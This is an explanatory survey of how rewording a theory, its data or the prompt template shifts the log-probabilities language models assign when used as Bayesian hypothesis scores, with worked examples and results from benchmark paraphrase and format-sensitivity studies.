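# How Paraphrase and Prompt Format Change the Scores Language Models Give to Hypotheses

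## What does it mean for a language model to score a theory, and why should wording not matter?

A language model is a computer program that, given the beginning of a text, computes how probable each possible continuation is. Researchers have started to use these probabilities to compare theories. They write a theory in ordinary prose, put it in the model's input (the prompt), and read off the probability the model assigns to some observed data. They can then use Bayesian inference to convert these probabilities into degrees of belief in the theories.

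A prompt has to state a theory in words, and the same theory can be stated in many ways. "The numbers are even" and "the numbers are divisible by two" make the same claim. If a model gives the same data different probabilities under these two sentences, part of the result comes from the phrasing. Below, "theory" means the content of a claim about how some data arise, "wording" means a string of text that states it, and a theory's "meaning class" is the set of all wordings that state it.

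### Prior, likelihood, posterior

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) uses a guessing task called the Number Game, which is small enough to work through by hand. A player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 from a hidden set and has to work out what the set is. If the numbers are 16, 8, 2 and 64, the set could be powers of two or even numbers, but most people will strongly prefer powers of two.

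Bayes' rule explains why. The prior is the probability a person gives a theory before seeing the data, and the likelihood is the probability of the data if the theory is true. If the examples are drawn at random from the hidden set, each has a probability of 1/7 under the powers-of-two theory, because there are seven powers of two from 1 to 100 (counting 1). The four together have a probability of 1 in 2,401. There are fifty even numbers, so under the even-numbers theory the same four examples have a probability of 1 in 6,250,000. The ratio of the two likelihoods, about 2,600, is the Bayes factor. It measures how strongly the data favor one theory over the other, regardless of the priors.

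The posterior is the probability of the theory after seeing the data. With T for the theory and D for the data, Bayes' rule reads:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

For a finite list of theories, P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over the whole list (*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, 2026). P(D) is the same for every theory, so it cancels when two theories are compared, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor. Someone who first thought "even numbers" three times as plausible as "powers of two" should end up favoring "powers of two" by about 870 to 1.

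Likelihoods quickly get very small, so people work with their logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. The unit for natural logarithms is the nat. One nat multiplies odds by about 2.72, and 2.3 nats multiply them by ten. The Bayes factor of 2,600 is 7.9 nats.

### From next-token probabilities to a hypothesis score

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything that came before. The probability of a whole string is the product of these:

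p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To get a score without having the model write anything, a researcher feeds it the complete text and reads the probability it assigns to each token in that text.

The hypothesis score applies this to data under a theory. Let w be a wording of the theory, d the string that records the data, and t the template, meaning the text and layout around them: instructions, labels, separators, order. The score is

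log p(d | t, w)

and it plays the part of the log-likelihood in Bayes' rule. The table works it out with made-up probabilities, treating each number as one token and ignoring the commas.

| Wording in the prompt: "The set is…" | 16 | 8 | 2 | 64 | Product | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the powers of two" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.003 | −5.81 |
| "1 and every number reached from it by doubling" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.0006 | −7.42 |
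| "the even numbers" | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0000024 | −12.94 |

The top two rows state the same theory. The Bayes factor relative to "the even numbers" is 1,250 with the first wording and 250 with the second. This gap of 1.61 nats is a wording effect, the part of a score that changes when the theory and the data stay the same. The exact log-likelihood for powers of two is −7.78, so both scores are wrong. Agreement between the two wordings would not be enough to make the scores right, since a model could consistently give −5.81 to both.

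Scores of this kind are already in print. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues took very short theories, such as a speaker's favorite author being William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The prompt contains some conversation, then the statement about the author, then the words "I prefer reading". The score is the summed log-probability of what follows, for instance "social observers". Subtracting the score under one author from the score under the other gives the log-likelihood ratio:

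log [ P(x | c₁, h, k) / P(x | c₂, h, k) ]

where x is the evidence, c₁ and c₂ are the two classes (here the two authors), h is the conversation so far and k is the category (here novelists). By Bayes' rule this number should equal the shift in the log odds between the authors once the evidence is in. Imran and colleagues measured that shift separately, by putting the evidence first and scoring the authors' names. Over 6,460 combinations the two quantities correlated at 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and at 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The odds moved too little, though: in the models they tabulate, the slope of actual on expected shifts lay between 0.30 and 0.48, where a consistent reasoner would have 1.

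These models were small by current standards and trained only to predict text. The lead-in phrases also stayed the same within each category, so the experiment doesn't show how a paraphrase such as "the writer I like best is" would have changed the ratio. Imran and colleagues themselves doubt whether summed token probabilities accurately represent a model's credence.

A string's probability can be used in a Bayes factor without any theory in the prompt, in which case there is no wording of a theory to vary. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) compares the hypothesis that a grammar produced a sentence with the hypothesis that the words were chosen uniformly at random, using the language model's distribution in place of the grammar.

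### What the scores are for

Some of the demand for scoring theories written in English comes from cognitive science. Ellis models human concept learning by having a language model propose theories in English and then weighing them by Bayes' rule, and *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) extends the approach to a learner that picks its own experiments. Both have a model translate each theory into code and run the code to decide which data fit, so wording can affect the likelihood only by leading to a different program. Ellis notes that a neural network could link theory and data directly instead, and some later work lets a language model judge the fit. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) have the model apply each prose hypothesis to the inputs. In classification tasks, they credit log 0.95 for a correct prediction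 and log 0.05 for a wrong one, so a rewording that flips a single prediction moves the score by 2.9 nats. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, mostly use code but query a language model in a shopping task, because a Python program cannot in general express whether a shampoo fits a customer's answer. In AI safety, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals. It would use neural networks trained to approximate a posterior over theories, and it would estimate the risk of an action by averaging over all the plausible theories. If phrasing changed the weights on those theories, it could also change the estimated risk.

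### The theory as a condition

The wording of a theory can affect these calculations, whether the model conditions on the theory or scores it as a string. The wording of the data and the prompt template can affect them too. These cases do not all require the same kind of invariance.

In the hypothesis score the theory is a condition: it sits in the prompt, and the model scores the data that follow. Here invariance is a plain requirement. By definition P(D | T) = P(D and T) / P(T). Two wordings of one theory are true in exactly the same circumstances, so replacing one by the other changes neither the top of the fraction nor the bottom. Writing M(T) for the meaning class of T, the requirement is

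log p(d | t, w) = log p(d | t, w′) for all w, w′ in M(T)

Equivalent statements should get equal probability because a probability belongs to an event, not to the phrase that describes it. This principle is called extensionality. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, writes the same condition as a "law of one price", q(φ; c) = q(φ; c′), for a claim φ in any two contexts c and c′ that preserve its meaning.

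Suppose a model prices a claim at 0.6 in one wording and at 0.5 in another. A bettor can sell the model a contract that pays 1 if the claim is true for 0.6, buy it back under the other wording for 0.5, and keep 0.1 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. The same argument applies to a likelihood if the bets are conditional on the theory, with all money returned if the theory turns out false. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the largest guaranteed profit to measure incoherence in forecasts about stock returns, and finds that irrelevant details in the context could raise that profit tenfold.

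One objection to requiring that wording not matter is that language models learn from text, where style is evidence about who is writing. This is correct as far as it goes. Dragonevskiy gives a simple example in which half the writers in a corpus assert φ, half deny it, and the two groups tend to write differently. If 70% of the writing in one style comes from people who assert φ, a perfect predictor gives φ a probability of 0.7 in that style and 0.3 in the other. Both probabilities are correct for the corpus. He replies that someone who questions a deployed model chooses the phrasing freely, so it carries no evidence about φ. That seems right for scoring theories, since a researcher who changes "even" to "divisible by two" has learned nothing about the numbers. But the reply also implies that a model can be excellent at predicting text and still give scores that depend on wording.

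*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) asked three models for probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers obeyed extensionality and two other basic rules, using ten scenarios per rule. When each question went into a separate chat, violation rates were above 50% for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. Hypothesis scores normally come from separate prompts, one per theory, so the higher rates are the relevant ones.

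All this assumes that somebody can tell which wordings are equivalent. The examples in "the even numbers, such as 10 and 20" hint at which data to expect, so the phrase is not a harmless paraphrase of "the even numbers". In other cases, equivalence is harder to establish. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out that causal models with different syntax can mean the same thing and so be true together, and that their system would have to learn which ones do.

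### The theory as the string being scored

Things are different when the model scores the theory's own text, for example to get a prior. "The even numbers" and "the multiples of two" state one theory, but writing the first and writing the second are different events, and extensionality does not ask for different events to be equally probable. What has to match the theory's probability is the total:

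P(T) = Σ p(w | t), summed over all w in M(T)

Suppose a model, asked to name a hidden set, gives 0.06 to "even numbers", 0.02 to "multiples of two" and 0.01 to "numbers divisible by two". It gives 0.07 to "powers of two" and 0.005 to other ways of saying that. Going by the single most probable string, powers of two win. Going by the totals, even numbers win, 0.09 to 0.075. (The literature calls this splitting of probability among synonyms surface form competition.)

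Published methods still often score a single string. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) ranks scientific hypotheses by token-level log-likelihoods aggregated over the hypothesis text, so its ranking will favor familiar phrasing as well as plausibility. One of the two priors in Ellis is the log-likelihood of the English concept under a small language model. Priors that count words depend on phrasing even more obviously. For number concepts, Piriyakulkij and colleagues make the prior proportional to e^(−word count). "Even numbers" has two words and "numbers that are divisible by two" has six, so the longer wording lowers the same theory's log prior by four nats, which divides the prior by about 55. The prior in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* is inversely proportional to word count, so the longer wording would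 divide it by only three.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues make a theory's prior fall exponentially with the number of bits needed to express it "in some chosen language", but they don't specify the language. If "needed" means the shortest possible statement, each theory at least has a single prior once the language is chosen. Zhang and colleagues avoid the issue. They regard the prior probability of a prose hypothesis as intractable to compute and only draw samples from the prior.

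Summing over the meaning class may give a theory a large total because it has many natural phrasings. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) discusses a method in which a language model writes candidate statistical models from an informal description, and mentions the objection that hypotheses the model expresses "in many guises" get inflated weight. It answers that the method's inference is still correct for its prior, and that the objection is about whether anyone should want that prior. The sum gives the probability that the model will state the theory in some form, and a user may have good reasons to prefer another prior.

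### The data and the template

The data are also a string that the model scores. "16, 8, 2, 64" and "sixteen, eight, two, sixty-four" record the same observations, and there is no reason for them to be equally probable as text. The probability of one data string splits into two factors:

p(d | t, w) = p(D | t, w) × p(d | D, t, w)

The first factor is the probability of the observations, however they are written, and the second is the probability of writing them this way. If the second factor is the same under every theory, it cancels from the Bayes factor. But it may differ, because a theory that spells out "two" could make spelled-out data more probable. The model might then assign the observations the same probability under two wordings of one theory but score the string differently. Specifying the data format in the instructions should reduce this difference by pushing the second factor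 toward one for every theory.

The template makes no claim about how the data arose, so it should not affect which theory wins. It may still affect the raw scores. If changing the label "Data:" to "Observations:" lowers every score by two nats, the posterior stays exactly where it was. If the change lowers the score of one theory by two nats and leaves its rival alone, the odds between them shift by a factor of 7.4. For posterior inference, then, the requirement on templates concerns differences. For wordings w₁ and w₂ of any two theories, and any two templates t and t′:

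log p(d | t, w₁) − log p(d | t, w₂) = log p(d | t′, w₁) − log p(d | t′, w₂)

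## How much do scores move when a statement is reworded?

Most measurements of how rewording affects scores come from multiple-choice tests. Testers usually put the question in the prompt, compute the log-probability of each answer as a continuation, and take the most probable answer as the model's choice. These tests therefore vary the wording of the answer being scored while keeping the question fixed. In a hypothesis score, the theory is part of the text the model is conditioned on, and there is much less evidence about the effect of rewording that text.

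### Models that read the same documents in different words

A model may give a correct answer a low score because it hasn't learned the fact, or because its training text mostly worded the fact differently. To separate these causes, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). At each size, they trained one model on English text and another on a machine translation of that text into Spanish. Each language had its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and a token covered about five characters in both. At the smallest size, they also trained a second English model on the same text after it had been translated into Spanish and back. Since all models of the same size were trained on the same documents, they should do about equally well on a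 test in their own language.

Under log-likelihood scoring with five worked examples in the prompt, the 1B English model scored 2.3 percentage points higher than the Spanish one on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and 2.7 points higher on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. At 3B, the MMLU gap was 3.8 points. Gaps were smaller on HellaSwag (0.8 to 1.6 points), where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, and the ARC-Easy gap had nearly disappeared by 8B.

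The comparison within English is cleaner because differences between languages can't explain the gap in scores. On ordinary English tests, the 1B model trained on the original text scored 72.3% on ARC-Easy and 44.5% on HellaSwag, while the one trained on back-translated text scored 70.0% and 40.1%. Some of this gap may be due to content lost in translation. Three language models graded 500 of the Spanish translations and gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for preserving meaning and 4.4 for completeness, and translating the text back into English could lose more.

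Testers often correct log-likelihoods for length, since every additional token lowers the sum. On ARC-Easy at 1B, the uncorrected gap between English and Spanish was 5.3 points in prompts without worked examples. Dividing each score by the number of characters widened the gap to 5.9, and dividing by the number of tokens widened it to 8.0. Another correction, pointwise mutual information, subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question:

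PMI(a, q) = log P(a | q) − log P(a)

This should remove the advantage of strings that are common anyway, but it left a gap of 4.4 points and cut the English model's accuracy from 71.6% to 61.2%.

When the two models wrote out their own answers, they tied at 33%. Janeiro and colleagues take the tie as a sign of equal knowledge, but that test supplied five worked examples and the others supplied none. The prompts without examples also used English labels for the Spanish model. With Spanish labels and five examples, the uncorrected gap was 1.8 points in the run they report, so much of the 5.3-point gap came from the prompt. Correcting for length in characters still widened the gap, to 4.3 points.

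### Rewording only one of the answers

To see how much the phrasing of a single answer matters, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write five paraphrases of every answer option. They then replaced the correct answer with the version to which the tested model assigned the highest probability, and left the wrong answers unchanged. The table shows the resulting percentage accuracy in English. For the last column, they replaced all the options in the same way.

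| Model | Test | Original wording | Best version of the correct answer only | Best version of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | ARC-Easy | 72.3 | 79.9 | 70.4 |
| 1B | HellaSwag | 44.5 | 50.2 | 41.5 |
| 3B | ARC-Challenge | 46.9 | 61.3 | 48.3 |
| 8B | ARC-Challenge | 54.4 | 68.2 | 56.7 |
| 8B | MMLU | 41.2 | 69.6 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ARC-Challenge | 66.2 | 72.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 54.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |

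According to the paper's introduction, rewording the correct answer raises accuracy by 5 to 8 points. The 1B results on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag fit that range, but the gain was about 14 points on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, and nearly 30 on MMLU. Rewording only the wrong answers lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points on the ARC tests and by 6 to 10 on HellaSwag.

These figures show the effect of taking the best of six versions, not the effect of a typical paraphrase. The best version can never score below the original, so this procedure would raise accuracy even if paraphrasing only added random noise to the scores. On MMLU, accuracy may also have risen because Claude answered each question in its own words, and the team added that answer to the correct option's versions if it was right. The wrong options received no such extra version. Janeiro and colleagues call the corresponding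 figures for their largest models an upper bound.

An experiment in which nobody picked the best version is a better guide to the effect of ordinary rewording. Researchers translated whole tests into Spanish and back, then gave them to the English models. Accuracy dropped by 0.4 to 1.3 points on ARC-Easy and by 1.5 to 3.7 points on HellaSwag, with the largest drop on each test at 8B. Arbitrarily rewording a whole test therefore changes average accuracy little, even though a well-chosen rewording of one answer often determines which answer the model picks.

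Larger models are less sensitive to rewording, but their scores still change. In four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, rewording only the correct answer raised accuracy by 3 to 13 points in English. The largest gain in Spanish was 22 points, for GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU.

### Scoring each answer by its best paraphrase

The proposed remedy, ParaEval, is the procedure in the table's last column. Let a⁽⁰⁾ be the original wording of an answer and a⁽¹⁾ to a⁽ᵏ⁾ its paraphrases. The answer's score is

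ŝ = max log P(a⁽ʲ⁾ | q), over j = 0, …, k

and the model's choice is the answer with the highest ŝ. The argument for the maximum is that the test should find out whether the model knows a fact in any form, so one natural wording with a high probability is enough. Wrong answers get their best wording too, which keeps the comparison fair.

Under this rule, the gaps between the English and Spanish models shrank to about half a point or less on every test and at every size. The gap between the ordinary and back-translated English models fell from 2.3 points to 0.1 on ARC-Easy. On HellaSwag, it went from 4.4 points in favor of the ordinary model to 1.3 in favor of the back-translated one, so the correction overshot there.

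Using more paraphrases narrowed the gaps. With paraphrases drawn at random from a pool written by three language models, the 1B gap on ARC-Easy fell from 2.3 points with one wording per answer to 0.5 with thirteen. On ARC-Challenge, the gap between English and Spanish accuracy fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B and from 4.0 to 2.7 for Nemotron 3 120B. These two models did not learn the same facts in both languages, so part of the remaining gap may be real.

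The choice of paraphraser matters more than Janeiro and colleagues suggest. They report that paraphrases from Gemini and GPT gave the same pattern as Claude's. But Gemini's paraphrases barely changed the English–Spanish gap on HellaSwag, which stayed at 0.8 points at 1B and went from 1.6 to 1.5 at 8B.

They also tried other ways to combine the versions. Averaging the log-likelihoods left a gap of 4.8 points on ARC-Easy at 1B, twice the gap with the original wording alone, presumably because each awkward paraphrase lowers an answer's average. Summing the probabilities left a gap of 0.6 points, close to the 0.3 left by taking the maximum. A theory's prior probability requires the total over a meaning class, and the sum is closer to that total than the maximum is. With six versions, the sum and the maximum can't differ by much, because the sum is at most six times the maximum, or 1.8 nats above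 it.

For tests in which the model's written answer must exactly match a reference, the researchers added paraphrases to the accepted references. The 1B gap fell from 2.2 points to almost nothing on Natural Questions and from 6.1 to 4.4 on TriviaQA, both sets of factual questions. The corrected version also used five examples and labels in the right language, so the drop can't all be attributed to the paraphrases.

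Accuracy only registers a change when one answer overtakes another. The log-likelihoods themselves, here from the 1B English model on ARC-Easy, show how far a single answer can move:

| Original wording | Score (nats) | Most probable paraphrase | Score (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" | −28.9 | "Streak test" | −10.6 | 18.3 |
| "Talc is softer than diamonds" | −18.5 | "Diamond is harder than talc" | −10.5 | 8.0 |
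| "parasite-host" | −4.2 | "parasitism" | −0.5 | 3.7 |
| "They slow down" | −9.9 | "Their speed decreases" | −8.2 | 1.7 |

The models tended to give a higher score to the standard name of a thing than to a description of it. The most extreme example is the streak test, a way to identify minerals, whose name is about 90 million times as probable as its description. The model answered the question correctly when the option used the name, but when it used the description, the model chose "Weigh the mineral", which scored −11.6. Much of the difference between name and description is due to length, and the two may not be quite equivalent to a model, which might have learned the term without learning what the test involves. The difference within the pair about talc and diamond is harder to explain in these ways. Both versions have five words and each implies the other, yet their scores differ by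 8 nats, a factor of about 3,000 in probability.

Shorter strings don't fully explain the results across the full test either. ParaEval picked the shortest option in 33.8% of English questions, the same rate as scoring with the original wording. Always picking the shortest option would get about 25% right, no better than guessing.

On average, the highest-scoring version of an answer beat the original by 1.5 nats for correct answers and 1.8 for wrong ones. These averages are close, but the gains can be uneven on individual questions. Under ParaEval, 102 of the 1B model's English answers on ARC-Easy went from wrong to right and 149 went from right to wrong, a net loss of 1.9 points. Roughly one answer in ten changed. Some of the answers that became wrong had been right because the wrong options were clumsily worded. For example, the wrong answer "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in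 later generations" gained almost 18 nats when it was reworded as "Genes can skip generations", and it then scored higher than the right answer.

### Restating theorems in the prompt

In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) reworded statements in the prompt. They had GPT-4o write 657 restatements of 103 theorems, about six per theorem, from Mathlib, a library of mathematics with computer-checked proofs. One kind of restatement turns an inequality around, so that "√x ≥ 0" becomes "0 ≤ √x". Another replaces a term with its definition, so that "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors". Nine models had to answer TRUE or FALSE to each version, and the right answer was always TRUE.

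The main measure is the semantic consistency rate, the share of theorems for which a model answers every version correctly. It ranged from 54.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 83.5% for DeepSeek V3. The two models' accuracies on single items were much closer, at 85.7% and 96.3%.

Most of that contrast arises because six correct answers in a row are harder to get than one. On unrelated items, a model that is right 96% of the time would get six in a row 78% of the time, and a model that is right 86% of the time would do so 40% of the time. Thomas and Thomas checked this on a first set of 50 theorems by shuffling each model's right and wrong answers across all items. From accuracy alone, they would have expected consistency rates to span 40 points, but the actual span was 32. Consistency was about 9 points higher than in the shuffled data, which means that a model's errors cluster on particular theorems.

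Another measure holds difficulty fixed. It is the percentage of theorems answered correctly in the original wording that the model then gets wrong in at least one sound restatement. On 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording, this rate was 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the 84 such theorems in the full set, the rates were 9.5% and 41.7%. Most of the other models were too close together for a test of 50 theorems to distinguish their rates.

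The flips recur across repeated runs, so they are not random variation. When the two researchers sampled each answer eight times, Haiku got some restatement wrong in at least six of the eight samples for 35.4% of the theorems it knew. Including less consistent errors raised this only to 37.5%. The kinds of rewording that caused errors also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 16.7% of the reversed inequalities and GPT-4o on none, while GPT-4o failed on 10% of the unpacked definitions and Sonnet on 6%. A figure for sensitivity to wording measured on one kind of paraphrase will therefore not apply to another.

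To check that the models were not simply biased toward answering TRUE, Thomas and Thomas wrote a subtly false counterpart to each of the 50 theorems. Haiku judged 82% of the false statements correctly in every version, but only 50% of the true ones. Rewording more often made it reject a theorem it had accepted than accept a false statement.

Incorrect paraphrases caused some of the apparent failures. GPT-4o restated one theorem as "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each". This is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1, so the models that answered FALSE were right. Of 15 restatements that changed a logical connective, 7 were wrong in this way. Excluding them lowered the failure rate for that kind of paraphrase from 22% to about 11%. Janeiro and colleagues found a lower error rate in a very small check, rejecting one of the 20 English paraphrases they read. Theories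 in prose have no formal statement to compare a paraphrase with, so researchers testing them could easily mistake a change of meaning for an effect of wording.

TRUE and FALSE are also coarse measures, so the flip rates miss any shift in probability that doesn't change the answer. For example, if rewording lowers a model's probability for TRUE from 0.95 to 0.60, the log odds fall by 2.5 nats but the answer is still TRUE.

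### Reworded theories

A direct test would compare the log-probabilities a model gives to the same data when one theory is worded in several ways and the template is kept fixed. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Imran and colleagues did not vary the phrasing, and the extensionality test of Filbry and colleagues does not condition on a theory.

The closest design comes from research on the inner workings of language models, where a "feature" is a pattern of internal activity and a short English explanation describes the kind of text that activates it. Such an explanation is a small theory, and the text is the data. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes an experiment that scores each explanation and three paraphrases of it on the same held-out text. The same design, with the log-probability of the data as the score, would show how wording affects the scores of theories.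 *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) also uses hypotheses and evidence. One of its tasks is to judge whether a new sentence strengthens or weakens a claim, such as that a woman at a bowling alley is getting a strike. But the task covers only the direction of the evidence, while a Bayes factor also measures its strength.

For sizes in nats, the best available substitute is an index that Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, built for questions and instructions. They let a model respond to one prompt, x, and then score that response, y, under an equivalent prompt, x′. With L for the number of tokens in the response, the shift per token is

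(1/L) × | log P(y | x′) − log P(y | x) |

and the index averages this over all pairs of equivalent prompts. As in a hypothesis score, the reworded text is in the condition and the scored text stays the same. For paraphrases of open-ended instructions, the average shift across eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters was between 0.24 and 0.66 nats per token. In all four model pairs the version trained to follow instructions was more sensitive than the plain text predictor. Llama 2 7B, for instance, went from 0.25 to 0.66.

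At 0.25 nats per token, the score of a 20-token record would shift by 5 nats, enough to multiply a likelihood by about 150. This estimate may be too high for theories, because the index scores the model's own response to x rather than real data. The prompt x made that response likely, so switching to another prompt will tend to lower its probability. The index also doesn't measure how much of the shift would be common to rival theories and so cancel from the odds. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) reports a more encouraging result: its calibrated estimates stayed largely stable under paraphrase, though they do not use the raw scores.

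The ParaEval results apply best to text that the model scores as it would an answer, namely the data and, for some priors, the wording of the theory. Replacing a standard name with a description in either one could lower the score by many nats.

The sizes of these changes don't carry over to a theory in the condition, because the theory's own wording isn't scored there. A long or unusual wording can change a hypothesis score only by changing the model's predictions for the text that follows, so the errors are probably smaller than the figures for answers suggest. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) also argues that paraphrases encode different amounts of information, so a model need not give them similar probabilities. The 18-nat difference between "Streak test" and its description may therefore not be an error.

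The best-paraphrase rule doesn't transfer either. Suppose a theory says a coin is fair, and a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 under one wording of the theory and 0.4 under another. Choosing the better wording after seeing the result credits the theory with 0.6 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The two scores add up to 1.2, so they are not probabilities. A theory would get more undeserved credit if its paraphrases disagreed more or if there were more of them to choose from.

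## How much do scores move when only the template or the order changes?

Unlike a paraphrase, a change of layout can't accidentally alter what a theory claims, so any change it causes in the odds between two theories is a model error.

### Colons, capitals and spaces

The best-known measurements come from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Their tool, FormatSpread, builds prompt formats from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling text. A format consists of fields such as "Passage: …", joined by a string such as a line break. Each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for the data. Other rules cover lists of options, which may be labelled with letters or Roman numerals in various kinds of brackets.

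Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. A variant can change "Passage" to "PASSAGE" but not to "Text". The worked examples in the prompt and their order stay fixed. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy over a set of equivalent formats.

Running every format on every question would take too many evaluations, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling to choose which formats to test. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. In each round it draws one value from every distribution, runs the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution with the results. Promising formats therefore get more tests. Half the evaluations go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, this method came within 1 point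 of the true spread, while dividing the evaluations equally among the formats came within 4.

Sclar and her team tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points across models and tasks, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. With 320 formats and one worked example in the prompt, the median gap was 17 points for LLaMA-2-70B (maximum 88) and 6 for GPT-3.5 (maximum 56).

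Even a median spread measures the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so it grows as researchers try more formats. Going from ten formats to twenty should widen the spread by at least 5 points on about one task in six. The effect of one small edit is a better guide to the typical case. When Sclar and colleagues changed a single separator, space or similar detail and took the most probable answer as the model's choice, accuracy moved by 5 points or more in 11% of cases.

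A few of these edits had large effects. On a task that sorts passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. On another task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61% to 71%.

The effects of edits were hard to predict. When the researchers made two edits in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three accuracies came in random order. How well a format worked for one model was also only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so a researcher can't choose a reliable template by copying one that worked for a different model.

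### Accuracy in newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on altered versions of popular tests. The alterations included padding, which adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt, and paraphrases of the question by GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy seven of the models lost between the original prompt and the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

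| Model | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The paper's abstract gives a maximum drop of about 21%, close to the drop for the smallest Llama model under padding. The two commercial models lost less than 2 points to padding. In the open models, padding the edges of the prompt with meaningless characters lowered scores far more than rewording the whole question did. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language.

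They also divide the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

A question that a model answers correctly under eight prompts out of ten contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the average in the second part, while a question it always gets right or always gets wrong contributes 0. The second part made up about half of the total in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

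These shares look large next to the small drops in the table, partly because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. A strong model's results also vary little in total, so even a small prompt effect can make up a large share. At 95% accuracy the total variance is 0.0475, and a quarter of that would arise if the model answered about 7% of the questions correctly under eight prompts in ten and its results on the rest never changed. The shares cover typos and added text as well as padding. Because each prompt ran only once, random variation between runs also counts as a prompt effect, so Romanou and colleagues treat the second part as an upper bound.

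### From accuracy to nats

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much probabilities move. A shift of several nats doesn't affect accuracy if the model's answers stay the same, but a shift of half a nat toward one label can change most of the answers if the model is nearly undecided on every question. The jump from 4% to 83% on the stereotype task may partly reflect such a small shift. Guessing among four types should get roughly a quarter right, so an accuracy of 4% suggests that the colons pushed the model toward a wrong label.

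POSIX, an index built by Chatterjee and colleagues, avoids both problems. Like a hypothesis score, it is based on the log-probability of a fixed string, and it measures how much that log-probability changes when the prompt changes. It doesn't use the correct answer, and it can be large even if every prompt produces the same response. Because it averages over all pairs of prompts, it reflects the effect of a typical prompt change, not the worst one.

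Chatterjee and colleagues wrote 20 templates using the FormatSpread grammar and tested eight models. On MMLU questions, changing the template shifted log-probabilities by 0.8 to 1.7 nats per token, while paraphrasing the question shifted them by less than 0.2 in seven of the eight models. On open-ended instructions, changing the template shifted them by only 0.12 to 0.37 nats per token, and in most models paraphrasing shifted them more.

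The MMLU responses were five tokens long, so the total shift per response was about four to eight nats. Some of this shift is probably harmless for scoring theories. A multiple-choice answer needs only a letter, and the other tokens are likely to be punctuation, layout or further text, which a template can legitimately influence. A researcher who scores data under a theory can fix the data's format and leave layout tokens out of the sum.

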